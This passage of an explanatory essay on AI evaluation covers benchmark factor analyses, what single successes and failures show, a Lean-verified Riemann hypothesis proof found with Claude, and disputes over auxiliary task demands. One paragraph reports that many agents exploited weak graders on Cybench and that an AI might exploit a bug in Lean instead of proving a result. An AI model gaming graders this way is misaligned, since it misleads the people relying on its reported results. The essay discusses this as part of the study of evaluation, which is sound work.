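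But a version with the same curve and no information about size found almost the same three shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve, rather than the adjustment for size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size improved two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity, although the simpler version fitted the data more closely. When Kearns predicted scores on tasks he had held back, the combined model had a lower average error than an earlier method (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

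A general capability may still be real even if test scores rise with model size. Children's reading scores rise with age because older children have learned to read better, and larger models may likewise be more capable in general. But a high correlation between two reasoning tests is weak evidence that they measure reasoning, because almost any two sets of test scores that rise with size would correlate.

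### When two checks of validity disagree

Companies increasingly use economic benchmarks such as GDPval, which test models on paid work, to decide which model to buy. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether these benchmarks measure anything that ordinary tests miss. Zhu took twelve benchmarks, four of them economic, from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and used the 96 model configurations (models at a particular effort setting) that had scores on all twelve.

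The average correlation was 0.79, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. Developers rarely publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu used release dates instead, and these explained about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error included no reduction.

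Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a separate factor. By the rule he had chosen in advance, they did not, because one factor was enough for all twelve benchmarks.

For his predictive check, he held back one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variation, and a version with three factors explained 80.8%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would readily explain. So the scores contained useful differences between models that a single average missed, even though the economic benchmarks did not form a separate group.

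The two results can both be right, because a pattern too small to count as a new factor can still improve a prediction. A new factor has to account for more variation than one would expect in random data, which is hard with only 96 configurations. The predictive result held for the linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted the academic benchmarks better than one average did, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work. And because the other three economic benchmarks stayed among the eleven, the check can't show that the economic group adds anything of its own.

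Zhu recommends that anyone who claims that a new benchmark measures something distinct should run both checks and report which one it passed. A benchmark that passes neither probably measures the same general progress as existing ones.

### Which claims a battery supports

A varied set of tests is good evidence that one model is generally stronger than another, especially if both were released at about the same time and have had similar practice. It also helps predict results on further tests of the same kind. In Zhu's data, predicting a model's score on an economic benchmark from its average on the other eleven benchmarks gave about half the typical error of assuming it would score the same as the average model.

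The claim that a model can do 90% of some kind of work needs more evidence than a ranking of models does, because accuracy fell on the rebuilt ImageNet even though the models' ranking held. The test items have to represent that work, and somebody has to check the scores against results on the job. A claim that the battery measures reasoning also needs discriminant evidence, which shows that the scores reflect reasoning rather than some other ability. This evidence is hard to find when nearly every test correlates with every other. Even a strong battery may not show how the model produces its answers.

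How much of this evidence someone needs depends partly on whom a mistake would harm. Koyejo notes that developers who misread a benchmark during training usually lose only their own time, while a system that passes a final check too easily can harm people who had no part in the decision. A company can try a model on its own tax forms before relying on it, but a regulator often has no such trial, and the developers it regulates will aim for whatever score the rule requires.

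## What a single success or failure can prove

A single test can settle some claims. If someone says that no AI system can do a task, one genuine success refutes the claim, however many failures came before it.

### What one success establishes

Even a lucky guess shows that a system's success rate is above zero, so a success is weak evidence of capability unless luck is a poor explanation for it. A random guess has a 25% chance of being right on a four-option question, but a random string of text has almost no chance of being a long, valid proof.

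One success reveals little about how often the system succeeds, particularly when nobody knows how many attempts there were. Over 500 independent attempts, a system with a 1% success rate is more than 99% likely to succeed at least once, and so is a system with a 90% success rate. A reader who hears only that the system succeeded at least once can't tell which rate it has.

One success is most valuable when someone wants the output itself. Suppose a programmer asks a model for the factors of 1,022,117 and it answers 1009 and 1013. Multiplying the two numbers confirms the answer, so the programmer has the factors, however the model found them. Shortcuts and memorised answers matter only if the programmer also takes the answer as a sign that the model could factor other numbers. To support that conclusion, the answer must at least be one the model couldn't have copied.

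### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) lie on a single line, apart from a family that mathematicians already understood. The positions of the zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, explains that Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper.

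The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of checked mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for full confidence. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

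An AI system that exploits weak graders, as many agents did on Cybench, might in principle exploit a bug in Lean instead of finding a proof. Two of the checkers guard against this because they have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory. The checkers also ran on an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes two separate checks that succeeded, one of all 175,187 files and one of a version that Anthropic staff and Claude had shortened to about 76,000 lines.

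With checks this strict, the number of earlier failed attempts hardly matters. If a false proof had a one in a million chance of getting past all the checkers, the chance that even one of a thousand false proofs would pass is only about 0.1%.

Claude couldn't have copied the proof either, because nobody had published one. According to Williams, the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a long draft with colleagues some months earlier. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the draft as a different argument that Masullo himself said was far from ready.

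Claude therefore contributed to a new proof. The checks show that the proof is correct but don't show who found it, so the evidence for Claude's part is mainly Alpöge's account. The proof's length supports that account, since no person could write 17 million lines in a few months.

Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus had not expected a proof until about 2035. But when a false pass is this improbable, a low starting probability makes little difference to the conclusion. If someone had given the proof one chance in a thousand, evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million would raise their confidence to 99.9%.

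### How much of the proof was Claude's

Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes both his own and Claude's contributions. Alpöge was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One of Claude's suggestions was to use a chain of √X theta lifts, a type of construction, for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

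Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the system for months. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, this result also seems to have needed the mathematician's expertise, unlike other recent results. By contrast, Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises coverage reporting that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

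A success by two partners doesn't show what either could have done alone. Some of the credit belongs to a person, as with the persona prompt that helped GPT-4.5 pass the Turing test. Marcus says that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found the proof on its own. That may be true, but having help doesn't prove that Claude needed it. To find out, researchers would have to test Claude alone, or with a less expert partner, on comparable problems.

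The proof also doesn't show how reliable Claude is, because that depends on how many equally hard problems Claude has failed to solve. The proof settles whether the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians also want to know why, and the output doesn't yet give them the explanation they want. An expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

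### Tasks without an automatic check

Marcus also doubts that the success will carry over to other fields. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics, and nothing similar exists for business or medicine. Marcus compares the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which was remarkable but led to little outside chess. Williams says that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

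When answers can be checked automatically, developers can reward the ones that pass during training. Later, the system can make many attempts and keep only one that passes, so even an approach that works once in a hundred tries may be good enough. Without such a check, somebody has to judge which attempt is best, which may be the hard part.

Researchers have therefore started to test judgement directly. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on recent tests by METR. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

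Results are harder to interpret when the only answer key is other people's judgement. If people often disagree with the experts who supplied the key, some of the experts' choices are probably debatable, and a model may lose points for a reasonable answer.

Expert judgement is also expensive, which makes it hard to build a large test. Suppose a model is asked to pick the better research proposal in each of 100 pairs, and its choices match the experts' 60% of the time. Guessing would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so this score is only two standard deviations above chance.

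Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, disputes the common argument that AI is improving only at tasks that are easy to check, and argues that AI can be worse at a task yet still improve quickly at it. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, and expects skills from checkable tasks to carry over to them. But even on this view, models are currently weaker at the harder-to-check tasks. For someone deciding what to trust a model with today, how much weaker matters more than how fast models are catching up, and the Riemann proof is little help in estimating that. The proof is also weak evidence of how quickly AI will change society, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities.

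### Why failure is weaker evidence

Claude had already failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis once. In August 2026, Anthropic asked an internal research version to attempt it. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Claude instead improved a related result, raising the share of the zeta function's zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic called this an unintended by-product of the request and did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

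By November, Claude had helped to prove the hypothesis, so anyone who concluded in August that it couldn't turned out to be wrong. But the later success doesn't show that the August version could have done it, because by then Claude had an expert guide, the model may have changed, and OpenAI had announced a result in October that Alpöge lists as the start of the advances leading to the proof.

A system can also fail because of an auxiliary demand, which is anything a test requires besides the capability it is meant to measure. Examples include an unusual answer format, a length limit and complicated instructions.

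Suppose a capable model solves a problem 90% of the time, and the test also has three auxiliary demands, each of which the model meets 80% of the time. If these are independent, it passes with a probability of

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46

Suppose also that a model without the capability never passes. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the capability should lower that only to about 35% after one failure. Without the auxiliary demands, they should lower it to about 9%.

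*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same abilities. The more demanding methods gave lower scores, especially for smaller models. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the capability gap between small and large models.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Researchers at Apple prompted a long dispute about auxiliary demands with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested models that reason in writing before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes

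2ᴺ − 1

moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to list every move.

The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning.

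Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Claude and later described as a joke that contained mistakes. One objection was that the full list of moves for a large puzzle doesn't fit within a model's output limit. When he instead asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they could solve the puzzle with fifteen discs.

The output limit explains only some of the failures. Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). At roughly ten tokens a move, that is enough to list every move for up to twelve discs, but the models were already failing at about eight. Writing a program is also a different test from listing the moves. Textbooks often use the Tower of Hanoi to teach programming, so the models may have remembered the solution.

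Strict scoring can also make small slips look like inability. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, it has a 73% chance of solving a five-disc puzzle without a mistake but only an 8% chance of solving an eight-disc one. This could explain part of the fall in accuracy, though not why the models wrote less reasoning.

Lawsen's other objection was correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and counted the models' answers to them as failures.

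*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated both experiments with changes. Models given only solvable River Crossing puzzles solved some with more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so length was no longer a problem, but the models still had difficulty at around eight discs.

The River Crossing successes are less impressive than they sound, because a puzzle that large has a solution only if the boat holds at least four people, and one pair can then ferry the others across one pair at a time. The impossible puzzles also don't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. So the test caused some of the original failures, and the models caused others. Those models date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to current ones.

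### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Auxiliary demands are especially misleading when they affect people and machines differently. For example, changes to a picture that are too subtle for people to see can make a network mislabel it, while people still label it correctly. Part of that difference could be that human eyes don't register such fine detail, rather than that people understand the picture better. Firestone suggests placing the same limits on both, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

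Networks also give confident labels to patterns that look meaningless to people. But a network usually has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say the picture shows nothing. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose between the network's label for such a picture and another label picked at random. The participants chose the network's label about three-quarters of the time.

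Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for ignoring the demands that can make a competent model fail. They discuss sentences with several nested clauses. In an earlier study, language models did worse than people on these sentences, but the people had practised with feedback and the models had received no examples. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, a large model did better than the people had. A critic could object that the examples taught the model the skill during the test, but the same objection applies to the people's practice.

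### Excusing every failure

If every failure can be blamed on the prompt, the format or the length of the answer, no result could count against a claim that a model is capable. Each failure may be weak evidence, but several together can be strong. Suppose a capable model would fail a test 60% of the time because of auxiliary demands, and an incapable one would fail it 95% of the time. One failure lowers the odds that the model is capable by only about a third, but ten independent failures lower them by a factor of about 100. It is therefore a large mistake to excuse the failures one at a time and then ignore all ten. If a single fault in the grader caused all ten, however, they are hardly better evidence than one.

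The best way to check whether a model failed because of an incidental demand of the test, such as the length of the answer, is to remove that demand and see whether the model succeeds, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did. Another way is to test whether the model can meet the demand on its own, without having to solve the problem. For example, if a model can copy out a list of 255 moves without a mistake, the length of the list alone doesn't explain why it can't solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs.

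Testers also have to avoid supplying the missing capability themselves. Clearer instructions may remove an obstacle, but a tester who adds hints until the model succeeds may give it the answer, as Clever Hans's questioners unknowingly did.

Some of these demands are part of the job a user needs the model to do. If a company's invoices arrive as scanned pages, a model that adds them up correctly only after somebody types them out can do the arithmetic but can't yet process the invoices.
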